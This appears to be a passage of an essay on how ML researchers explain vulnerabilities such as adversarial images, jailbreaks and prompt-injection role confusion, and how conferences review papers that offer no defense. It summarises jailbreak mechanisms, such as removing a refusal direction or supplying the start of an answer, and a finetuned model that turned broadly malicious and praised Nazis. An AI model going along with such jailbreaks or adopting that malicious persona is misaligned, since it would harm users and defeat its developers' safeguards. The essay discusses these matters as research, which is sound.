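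The researchers proved that such a gap can arise even in a very simple problem. Each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions, one centered on θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is a small multiple of d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. Resisting an attacker who can change every coordinate by ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples. The following sketch, which ignores constants, shows where that number comes from:

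1. The learner averages n examples to estimate θ. Each weight is then the true value, about 1, plus an error of about d^(1/4)/√n.
2. On an ordinary point, the errors have random signs and mostly cancel out, while the true values add up to a score of about d.
3. An attacker can match each change to the sign of the weight, errors included. As in the linear calculation above, the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors alone contribute about ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n.
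4. This is smaller than the score d only if √n is greater than ε · d^(1/4), so n must be greater than ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better on this problem. For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. But photographs don't form two round clouds, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many to collect.

The evidence about real images comes from training networks on different-sized subsets of three datasets. In each, networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On the largest dataset, SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did as training images were added.

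The theory also made a prediction that could easily have failed. If every input value is either −1 or 1, a classifier can undo small changes by rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so it needs no extra data to be robust. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so a similar step should help there but not on color photographs. When Schmidt and colleagues added such a step to their networks, the MNIST networks needed far fewer images to become robust, while the networks trained on CIFAR-10's color photographs hardly changed.

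### Training on extra images

The explanation suggested collecting more training data, but labeling each new image by hand is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) realized in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that most of the labels might be unnecessary. A robust classifier gives the same answer for an image and for slightly altered versions of it, and a developer can train for that consistency without knowing the right answer. They proved that in the two-cloud problem, unlabeled examples can supply nearly all the extra data.

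Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of new images.
3. Carry out adversarial training on both sets.

For CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabeled photographs to the 50,000 labeled ones. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method, and they attribute the gain to the new photographs. On SVHN, they tested how much the missing labels mattered. Accuracy under attack was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion, with a gain of four percentage points on CIFAR-10.

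Extra images alone didn't protect the classifier. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 photographs without adversarial training, it labeled 96.4% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack. So a shortage of data limits how well adversarial training works, but it doesn't explain why ordinary classifiers are vulnerable.

Researchers next turned to image generators for more images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained generators only on the CIFAR-10 training set and used their output as extra data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) did the same with a newer, better generator. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, at the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

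| Year | Extra training images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 47% |
| 2019 | None, with a newer form of adversarial training | 55.4% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabeled photographs | 62.5% |
| 2021 | Generated images | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Images from a better generator | 70.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the attacks also became stronger. The 2019 model with extra photographs later scored 59.5% on RobustBench's standard test, according to a copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website. Gowal and colleagues reported a gain of nearly nine percentage points over the best earlier model that used no outside images, and Wang and colleagues added another 4.6 points.

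Some of the progress came from larger networks and better training. The same copy of the ranking lists a small network by Gowal and colleagues that reached only 58.5% despite training on 100 million generated images. The 2019 experiments are therefore better evidence for the role of data than the trend over the years is.

The best model in the ranking, with 75.3% accuracy, still mislabels about a quarter of these small photographs when an attacker makes changes that people would hardly notice. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison ranks no models from after 2024. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which accuracy under attack leveled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

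Data can't be the only limit, since other changes also help. *MeanSparse* (2024) makes adversarially trained models more robust by blocking small variations in their internal activity. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier's representations of images to resemble an image generator's, which improves robustness beyond what the generated images provide.

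The benefits of more data also have limits. Carmon and colleagues got about half of their gain from the first 100,000 photographs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more training data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues report that even unrealistic random data can improve robustness. Such data should not help if the only problem is that networks have seen too few real examples.

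### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifier is responding to real patterns in the image, whereas the explanations so far treat an adversarial image as the classifier's mistake. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can change the faint ones without changing what people see.

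For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but stops being useful under attack. Suppose a texture makes certain pixels 0.005 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.005 darker in photographs of dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can give a photograph of a cat the texture of a dog.

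Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by deliberately training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier labeled it a cat.
3. They put it in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, the new set was full of mislabeled pictures.
4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

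If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it labeled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the researchers had chosen the new classes at random. In a stricter version, they gave every photograph of a given class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then get nearly every test photograph wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

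This result is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial changes only exploit quirks of one network. It also explains why the same image can fool several networks, since they may all have learned the same faint patterns. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep only robust features. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some resistance to attack.

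The account helped developers understand adversarial training better but didn't give them a new defense. If non-robust features improve accuracy, ordinary training will keep favoring them, so developers have to require robustness explicitly. The account also suggests that robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on unaltered images because they don't use some of the patterns that help classify those images.

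### How the features account held up

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in 2019, along with responses from the researchers. Gabriel Goh checked whether visible features had leaked into the relabeled training sets. He found some leakage in the set with random labels but not in the stricter one, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%. Eric Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that another network had misclassified, keeping the wrong labels, and it too did well above chance on correctly labeled images. A network can therefore learn a good deal from wrong labels without any attack, because the mistakes carry information about what the first network learned.

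Preetum Nakkiran's reply exposed the most important gap by showing that at least some adversarial images are bugs. He constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but not others. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with these images, the new network learned nothing useful about the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction, treating such "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of one particular set of weights, separate from images that work by adding or removing predictive patterns.

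*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful the faint patterns are. It took these non-robust features from ordinary classifiers and trained networks on them by other methods, including self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Good image features should be useful across training methods, but these were much less useful under the other methods. The paper describes them as shortcuts that work for one way of training. They help a classifier predict labels, as the original experiment found, but that doesn't make them a general property of what the photographs depict.

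*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the faint patterns are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a developer could not simply remove the non-robust features from the data and keep the robust ones, because the two overlap.

### Interference between features

A more recent explanation is again based on the network's internals. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines the resulting interference as the slight activation of other features when one is activated.

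To see how an attacker could exploit this, suppose a network represents "truck" along a direction that overlaps slightly with those of 100 unrelated features, so that raising any of them by 1 raises "truck" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of the 100 by only 0.1 raises "truck" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the image looks like a truck. As in the linear account, many small contributions add up, but here they come from overlapping features inside the network instead of individual pixels.

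Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was, and that making the network more robust through adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition.

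The toy results are good causal evidence in Woodward's sense, at least for toy networks. The ResNet18 result is weaker evidence because adversarial training changes many things at once, so superposition could decline as a side effect of robustness without having caused the vulnerability. A more convincing test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized classifier by some other means and check whether attacks became harder.

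### Which explanations can be true together

Some of these accounts contradict each other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an attacker can keep moving an image in one direction and the classifier will keep giving the same wrong answer, so adversarial images can't all lie in tiny scattered pockets. Carlini and Wagner also made images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, which means that not every altered image stands out from natural ones.

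The features account and the superposition account conflict only when someone presents either as the whole explanation. A network with enough room to keep its features apart should still learn the faint patterns and remain vulnerable if the cause is in the data, but should be much harder to fool, even on the same data, if the cause is interference. The relabeling experiment supports the features account for images that teach a new network something about the real classes. Nakkiran's images need another explanation, and interference within one network is plausible. Gorton and Lewis would need to show that interference also accounts for the first group of images to justify calling it the main cause.

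Boundary tilting, like the features account, involves directions that people hardly notice, but Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting. Patterns learned by overfitting shouldn't help a network label new photographs, but the patterns in the relabeling experiment did. Overfitting could still explain some of the images that don't transfer.

The data account fits well with the features account, even though they seem to disagree about whether more data would help. Non-robust features predict the label, so an ordinary network would keep using them no matter how many photographs it was trained on. Schmidt and colleagues' claim is about networks trained to resist attack, which need more examples because they have to learn to do without those features. Carmon and colleagues' results fit both accounts, since the extra photographs made networks more robust only with adversarial training.

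Linearity survives mainly as part of other explanations. The attacker in Schmidt and colleagues' proof adds up small errors in the weights, and the attacker in the superposition account adds up small overlaps between features. Goodfellow and colleagues correctly explained how small effects add up, but not why some classifiers have so many for an attacker to use while the classifier of black and white half-images has none.

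## How reviewers treat papers that offer no defense

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) published Ilyas and colleagues' paper in 2019, although it offered no new defense. One acceptance is little evidence of how reviewers usually treat such papers. The instructions that conferences give reviewers and the reviews that some venues publish are better evidence.

### What the rules ask for

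NeurIPS (2026) has authors assign each main-track paper to one of five types, and reviewers use the same form for all five but apply its criteria differently. One type, Negative Results, is for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. Such a paper "need not identify a path to mitigate the negative finding", so a reviewer who marked it down for lacking a defense would break the rules.

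To qualify for this protection, a paper must support its result with deeper analysis, not just report an experiment that turned out badly. The result must also change how researchers approach an important question and contradict a common belief. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate classes with a nonlinear boundary between them. The proof would be correct, clear and important, but it wouldn't qualify because it would surprise nobody.

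An explanation of a vulnerability is an awkward fit for the Negative Results type because, although the vulnerability is bad news, a claim about its cause is a positive finding. On its blog, NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples of Negative Results papers. One proved that several fairness criteria for risk scores can't all hold at once. The other showed that the usual explanations of why trained models do well on new data don't work for neural networks. It also suggested what the real cause might be, but NeurIPS considers the refutation its main contribution.

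By this standard, Carlini and Wagner's paper on the ten detectors would qualify easily, because it refuted an assumption that defenders relied on. Kandpal and colleagues' paper on duplicated text might not, because Lee and colleagues had already shown that duplicates matter, so a reviewer could call Kandpal's result expected, however useful.

Most explanatory papers probably belong under General, the type that NeurIPS expects most authors to choose. Reviewers of General papers consider whether a paper advances understanding, and NeurIPS tells them that originality doesn't require an entirely new method. They also consider whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, which an explanation alone usually doesn't. The guidelines for this type don't mention mitigation, so a defense isn't required, but reviewers can still ask for one.

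Nobody can change a paper's type after submission, so authors have to guess which objection they are more likely to face. Suppose Ye and colleagues had submitted their paper on role confusion to NeurIPS. Under Negative Results, reviewers could not have held the missing defense against it, but they could have objected that security experts already suspected that models confuse data with instructions. Under General, they could have complained about the missing defense, though the paper would not have needed to surprise anyone. The rules therefore give the least protection to a paper that confirms a common suspicion with much better evidence, although developers may need that evidence before they change anything.

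An explanation that relies on proofs, such as Schmidt and colleagues' account of training data, could be submitted under Theory instead. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize theory papers for lacking experiments, and says their new algorithms need not outperform the best applied methods.

ICML has no such types in its main track. The table compares its criteria with the two most relevant NeurIPS types.

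| Rules for 2026 | What can make a paper original | What can make it significant | Remedy required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, General | New insight or deeper understanding, with or without a new method | Better understanding, or a better way to do a difficult task | Not mentioned |
| NeurIPS, Negative Results | A finding that contradicts a common belief | A change in how researchers approach an important question | No |
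| ICML, main track | Improved understanding, with or without a new method | Better understanding, capabilities or practice | Not mentioned |

ICML also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a missing defense should not lower the soundness score of a paper that never claimed to offer one. Reviewers should reward authors for being open about limitations, and Ye and colleagues' list of open problems would qualify. But the overall recommendation depends heavily on impact. A weak accept, for example, is for a paper that others are likely to build on. A reviewer who thinks only defenses have much impact could recommend rejection without breaking any rule.

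### Reviewers who did not ask for a defense

NeurIPS published three reviews of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, and none lists the missing defense as a weakness. The first reviewer asked how the researchers built their altered training sets, and whether a model might overfit to the selected features. The second found the work sound but badly organized, with essential details in the appendices. This reviewer also questioned the definition of a useful feature, which considers features one at a time. For example, if one class of points forms a ring around another, neither coordinate alone predicts the class, but the distance from the center predicts it perfectly. The third praised the creative experiments and asked how much the results depended on the size of the alterations.

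After the researchers replied, the first two reviewers each raised their score by a point and the third kept theirs. According to the meta-review, which sums up the discussion for the conference, all the reviewers had agreed early that Ilyas and colleagues' work had merit and was original.

In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, the researchers argued that their simple definition of a feature was enough to describe and predict their experimental results. This is how one would defend an explanation, and the reviewers seem to have judged the paper as one. The researchers also emphasized that they were the first to build a dataset on which ordinary training produces a robust model. Reviewers may have seen this as a step toward a defense, although building the dataset requires a classifier that is already robust.

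### A referee who did

By contrast, Referee 2 for *Nature* objected to the lack of defenses in *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal version of Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. In the first round, the referee listed several major improvements needed before acceptance, including providing or evaluating defenses, or arguing that none were possible. In the second round, the referee objected that the paper still didn't evaluate any, and made defenses one of four conditions for a significantly different verdict. The others were a clear comparison with related work, a name that didn't misuse the term "emergent", and a rigorous mechanistic or conceptual analysis.

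Referee 1 recommended acceptance without asking for a defense. This referee found the jump from insecure code to hostility toward humans very surprising and took the amount of follow-up research as a sign of the paper's importance. Referee 2's demand for a defense did not prevent publication, and because it was one of several objections, it is unclear how much it affected that referee's verdict.

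Both referees wanted more explanation. Referee 1 complained that the first version mostly reported results and hardly discussed the hypotheses behind the experiments. Referee 2 asked what happened to the model's internal activations, whether the pretraining data could explain the effect, and whether the effect occurred outside programming. These were good questions, and Wang et al. and Vetter et al. pursued all three between them.

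Referee 2 also doubted the paper's interpretation of the teaching control, in which users asked for insecure code for a class. The referee thought these requests might have given the model a strong harmless context without affecting what it inferred about motives. Dubiński and colleagues later ran tests with questions about class materials, and the results gave this explanation some support.

The referee was less perceptive in asking for a defense. The manuscript's teaching control already contained the beginnings of inoculation prompting, though the referee didn't count it as a remedy. A defense written to satisfy the referee would probably have used a different method.

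In the second round, Referee 2 mainly objected that Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction made Betley and colleagues' result unsurprising. If one direction controls refusal, narrow training could weaken it and so reduce refusals on every subject. But this would explain only why a model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' model praised Nazis without being asked to, and the referee's own summary of the paper's first version included the finding that emergent misalignment differs from jailbreaking.

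### Awards, and the papers that nobody sees

Several of the best-known explanations did well at conferences. Conferences usually select a small share of accepted papers for talks, or "orals", and present most of the others as posters.

| Paper | Outcome | Remedy in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, on hidden gradients | ICML 2018, Best Paper Award | None |
| Wei and colleagues, on why jailbreaks work | NeurIPS 2023, oral | None tested |
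| Arditi and colleagues, on the refusal direction | NeurIPS 2024, poster | None, but a new way to remove refusals |
| Qi and colleagues, on the first few tokens | ICLR 2025, oral and Outstanding Paper Award | Two trial fixes |
| Ye and colleagues, on role confusion | ICML 2026, accepted | None |

ICLR's awards committee started with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally highly (ICLR, 2025). It chose three winners, ranking the finalists on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigor. Qi and colleagues also proposed fixes, which may well have helped their paper on practical impact, so their award is weaker evidence that reviewers value explanations without a defense. The oral presentation for "Jailbroken" is better evidence, because Wei and colleagues made suggestions about training and safeguards but did not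 test a defense.

All five papers are well known partly because conferences accepted them, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers reject similar work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference receives 100 explanatory papers with a modest defense and 100 equally good ones without. It accepts 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. Leaving out the defense cuts a paper's chance of acceptance by a third, yet anyone who denies the bias can point to 20 accepted papers. The public record doesn't solve this problem, because ICML publishes the reviews of every accepted paper but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

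A conference could settle the question with an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers one of two versions of the same explanatory paper, one with a short section on a weak defense and one without it. This would be a surgical intervention in Woodward's sense, changing only that section, so any consistent difference in scores would be due to it. The published reviews and awards include no such comparison, so they are not evidence of a general bias against explanations, but they don't rule one out either.

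### What security reviewers look for

USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, accepted a paper in 2026 that sets out to explain jailbreaks, even though security reviewers might be expected to care more about protection. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five language models. The attacks strengthened the components that favor a compliant answer and weakened those that produce a refusal. At the same time, the model's representation of a harmful request came to resemble that of a safe one. The two changes were strongly correlated across attacks and models. The abstract presents these findings as the contribution and mentions no defense.

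For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people who had served on the program committees of leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019 about how they judge papers. Nineteen said they looked for novelty, which for some included a new insight, while others mentioned a new solution, a new method or an advance over existing work. An explanation without a defense could easily satisfy a reviewer who wants an insight and disappoint one who wants a solution.

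The reviewers named 16 criteria for evaluating papers, only four of which came up in more than six interviews. They also named 52 "red flags" that lead to rejection, and described these much more specifically. Two reviewers thought that some may look for reasons to reject because the conferences are so competitive. I am guessing, but a missing defense could be a convenient reason, since a reviewer can notice it without checking the experiments. The interviews suggest that the outcome could depend on who reviews the paper. The interviewees considered decisions fairly consistent for very strong and very weak papers but partly random for those in between, and said that some authors resubmit a rejected paper almost unchanged until they get lucky.

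The interviews took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before most research on language-model attacks. A sample of 21 people is also too small to estimate how common any of these views is.

### Counting attacks and defenses

Some researchers believe the field has the opposite bias. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that publication favors people who find vulnerabilities over people who fix them. Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, removed duplicates, and classified each paper by its main contribution. The collection contained 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Across 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

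The imbalance varied by venue. Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defense papers, or 2.10 to 1. AI venues published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. At USENIX Security the ratio was 3.5 to 1. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which accepted all the papers in the table of outcomes above, each published slightly more defenses than attacks. Computer vision conferences raised the ratio for AI venues, with 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV.

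These figures depend heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. A survey of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model, cited 172 attacks and 5 defenses. A survey of defenses with mathematical guarantees cited 19 attacks and 162 defenses. If each paper counts once for every survey that cites it, the overall ratio of attacks to defenses is 1.40 to 1. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box survey and rises to 1.92 without the survey of guaranteed defenses. Attacks outnumber defenses in both cases, and in 11 of the 16 surveys, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

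Zhang also has no category for explanations. A paper counts as an attack if its main contribution is to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way to exploit a vulnerability, and as a defense if it prevents, detects, limits or certifies against one. Zhang puts everything else, including surveys and datasets, in a third category and drops that category from the analysis. This would exclude most explanatory papers, but many of them test their explanations with new attacks, as "Jailbroken" does, and an annotator could reasonably count those as attack papers. The 644 attack papers may therefore include a good deal of explanatory work, but the totals don't show how much.

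The study also counts papers that survey writers cited, so we can infer little from it about how reviewers treat submissions. Suppose the 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers in Zhang's collection came from 1,000 attack and 400 defense submissions to security venues. Reviewers would have accepted 18.9% of the attacks and 22.5% of the defenses, slightly favoring defenses even though about twice as many attack papers appeared. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how surveys represent the field and don't directly measure its output.

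### Should the field reward defenses more?

Besides citing the counts, Zhang argues that a defense is harder to publish than an attack. A researcher can publish an attack by showing that one system fails under favorable conditions, and every new model is another target. A researcher who proposes a defense has to show that it works across models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system much less useful. Later attacks may still break it, so defenses seem temporary, while attacks seem to reveal something lasting about how systems work.

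Preventing an attack can also take more resources than demonstrating it. An academic laboratory may be able to extract a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip it runs on, but preventing this can require redesigning the hardware. Companies have the resources to do this but often keep their defenses secret. The published literature may therefore contain fewer defenses than companies use, even if reviewers treat papers with and without defenses fairly.

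Some of this imbalance exists because it takes more evidence to show that a defense works than that an attack does, not because of reviewers' preferences. If conferences asked for less evidence that defenses work, they would get more defense papers but not necessarily more protection. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has already happened. According to the paper, researchers spent much of the past decade improving their scores on particular measures without rigorous, standardized tests. Later tests exposed flaws in most of the defenses that had seemed to work, so they added little measurable progress.

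Zhang considers the objection that researchers have to understand threats before they can defend against them, and that defenses built too early may be weak or misleading. The failed detectors of adversarial images support this objection, because their designers relied on a difference that attackers could remove. Zhang accepts that new areas may need more attack research, but replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples and some privacy attacks for years. If the imbalance existed only because the field was young, it should have shrunk as the field matured. In Zhang's data, it appeared around 2016, grew during the field's main period of expansion, and was largest in 2021.

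This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants more attacks of a familiar kind. It is much weaker against someone who wants explanations, because a long list of attacks doesn't explain why they work. Zhang lists adversarial examples among the well-studied areas, but researchers still disagree about what causes them. The widening gap doesn't show whether understanding kept up, because Zhang did not count explanations separately.

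A second objection is that the field already has enough ideas for defenses, and the hard part is making them work in real products. Zhang partly agrees and broadens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. Deduplication fits this view well, because the tools already existed and Kandpal and colleagues' evidence of how much deduplication reduced privacy risks was more useful to developers than another tool would have been.

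Zhang doesn't propose specific incentives or argue that every paper about a vulnerability must include a defense. Funding long-term work on defenses would be compatible with publishing papers that explain a vulnerability without offering a defense.

### Defenses that should not have passed review

Reviewers sometimes accept a paper whose defense doesn't work, even when the paper itself contains evidence that the defense fails. Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) describes two such cases from consecutive years of another leading security conference.

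The 2024 paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST digits when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No classifier can achieve this. A change of 0.5 can turn any pixel medium gray, so an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. The classifier then has to give the same answer for every image, and with ten possible digits, it will be right about 10% of the time.

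The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack but only 83% without one. Its authors explained that the defense removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

Changing one line of the test code reduced the accuracy to zero. The authors then released code with a new component that the paper had not described, and Carlini broke that version by changing one line too. A third version failed in the same way. The first two errors involved the technique that Athalye and colleagues had introduced for getting around hidden gradients. The first test used it where it didn't belong, and the second left it out where it was needed.

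The 2023 paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5. A change of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other, so 2.5 has no meaning on this scale.

Carlini and colleagues had pointed out the gray-image limit in two earlier papers. Researchers had known for years how to recognize such a mistake, but the reviewers didn't apply that knowledge. Carlini guesses that many people don't realize how hard these defenses are to build, so they don't think to consult an expert when a paper reports an extraordinary result. He adds that the reviewers, who are volunteers, may have had too much work.

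Carlini chose these two papers because their defenses were broken, so they don't show how often bad defenses pass review. They do show that a reviewer can't assume a defense works because a paper includes one. This matters for explanatory papers because a reviewer's request for a defense would usually come late. ICML's 2026 timetable gave authors and reviewers two weeks for discussion, with each message limited to 5,000 characters. Two weeks may be enough to add a defense that stops the attacks already in the paper, but it is much too short to design a good one, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and report the results.

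## Criteria drawn from comparing the cases

A reviewer who doesn't ask for a defense must still judge whether the explanation is good. Comparing the seven cases helps because some of their explanations held up and others misled people.

| Case | Claimed cause | Main test | Did it hold up? | Remedy and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (1998) | The database parses user text as part of the command | Working attacks, later a formal definition | Yes | Parameterized queries, available six years earlier |
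| Adversarial images (2014–2019) | Linearity; altered images as outliers; too little data; patterns people can't see | Changes to images, training sets and networks | Outliers no, the others in part | Adversarial training, made practical in the paper on linearity; extra data, a year after the data account |
| Hidden gradients (2018) | Defenses hide the direction an attacker needs | New attacks on nine defenses | Yes, but other mistakes also made weak defenses look strong | No new defense; a standard test after two years |
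| Memorized text (2020) | Repeated passages in the training data | Retraining without the repeats | Yes, with a correction for dataset size | Deduplication, tested the next year; partial |
| Refusal training (2023–2024) | Conflicting goals; refusals that depend on the first words; one internal direction | Supplying the start of an answer; removing the direction | Mostly, but there is more than one direction | Trial fixes in the paper on first words; ReFAT, three months after the direction; all partial |
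| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Training strengthens a malicious character | Changing the apparent motive; steering features | Mostly, but some results don't fit | Inoculation prompting, eight months after the discovery; partial |
| Role confusion (2026) | Models identify sources by how text sounds | Probes, rewording and declared sources | Mostly, but structure matters too | A detector after seven months; partial |

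The last column lists what followed each explanation, whether or not the explanation caused it. For example, placeholders existed before anyone diagnosed SQL injection, and inoculation prompting came more from a control experiment than from the persona features.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember explanations that led to a remedy. Suppose 200 papers explain a vulnerability and 20 of them lead to a remedy. If people still discuss 18 of those 20 but only 18 of the other 180, half of the papers they discuss led to a remedy, although only a tenth of all the papers did. Nobody knows how many explanations didn't lead to a remedy, so the table can't show how often explaining a vulnerability produces one. Comparing good and bad explanations of similar failures is safer, but even then a trait that the successful explanations share could be just as common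 among forgotten, unsuccessful ones.

### A method that works under the wrong explanation

A method can also work for reasons its inventors got wrong. The best-known example in machine learning is batch normalization, which makes neural networks train faster. For each value y that passes between two layers, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch of training examples and replaces y with

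γ · (y − μ)/σ + β

where the network learns γ and β. Before γ and β take effect, the values 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 and argued that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the later layers' inputs as the early layers learn, which forces the later layers to keep adjusting. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes this as the most widespread explanation of why the method works. But in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues found no link between the method's benefits and a reduction in the shift, and found that in one sense the method might not reduce the shift at all. They proposed instead that it makes the error change more smoothly as the network's weights change, and found that several other ways of normalizing the values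 do this too. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) includes a mathematical result that supports the smoothing account, but only in certain situations.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt used the original account of why batch normalization works as an example of speculation presented as explanation. The 2015 paper says that batch normalization makes the distribution of values change less during training, but it doesn't say how to measure the change. Others still repeated the account as a well-known fact. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that the vague definition makes the idea hard to falsify.

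Steinhardt admitted to the same fault in work on attacks. An earlier paper of his had said, without an experiment to measure it, that high-dimensional data gives attackers more room. The claim needed a test, because when Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits, the thousands of extra pixels gave attackers no advantage.

With both batch normalization and the ten detectors for adversarial images, good results gave people too much confidence in the explanation that came with the method. The mistake about batch normalization did developers little direct harm because the method worked anyway, but an attacker could exploit the mistake behind the detectors.

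### It predicts something new

Schmidt and colleagues correctly predicted that a rounding step would help with black and white digits but not with color photographs. But the unusual patterns that one team of detector designers had noticed in altered digits disappeared on photographs. Both ideas fitted the data that suggested them, so that fit could not show which was right.

A reviewer should ask for at least one result that could have contradicted the explanation, from a model, dataset or attack that wasn't used to develop it. Predictions about models that don't exist yet are too much to ask for, and exact numbers are unnecessary. For example, developers could act on the finding that duplicates in training data increase memorization before anyone had measured the size of the effect.

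### Changing the cause changes the failure

Lee and colleagues tested the role of duplicates in the most direct way, by removing them and training again.

Inside a network, it is easy to confuse a cause with a sign of it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper on steering models away from prompt injections, describes an internal direction that cleanly separated attacks in held-out data, but steering the model along it left attack success at about 30%. The refusal direction, by contrast, passed the same kind of steering test.

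A reviewer should ask the researchers to change the supposed cause of the vulnerability and, as a control, to make an equally large change to something else. Researchers who can't see inside the model can change the input or the training data instead. A reviewer can't reasonably insist on a precise edit inside every model, or on retraining a commercial one.

### It does better than its rivals

Ilyas and colleagues' stricter relabeling experiment ruled out an obvious rival to their explanation, because a network that had learned visible shapes would have done worse than guessing. The evidence on superposition in ResNet18 doesn't rule out rival explanations in this way.

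Authors should identify the strongest rival explanation and run an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results. A reviewer who thinks they chose the wrong rival should name a better one, since other explanations are possible for any paper's results. Reviewers should not ask authors to rule out an explanation that is compatible with their own. For example, conflicting goals and refusals that depend on the first few words of the response can both make a model easy to jailbreak.

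### It has limits and could be wrong

Athalye and colleagues made their explanation testable by saying which of the nine defenses hid their gradients and which did not, and by listing signs that others could check. The persona account of emergent misalignment is harder to test if its definition of malice is broad enough to include a liking for bad music.

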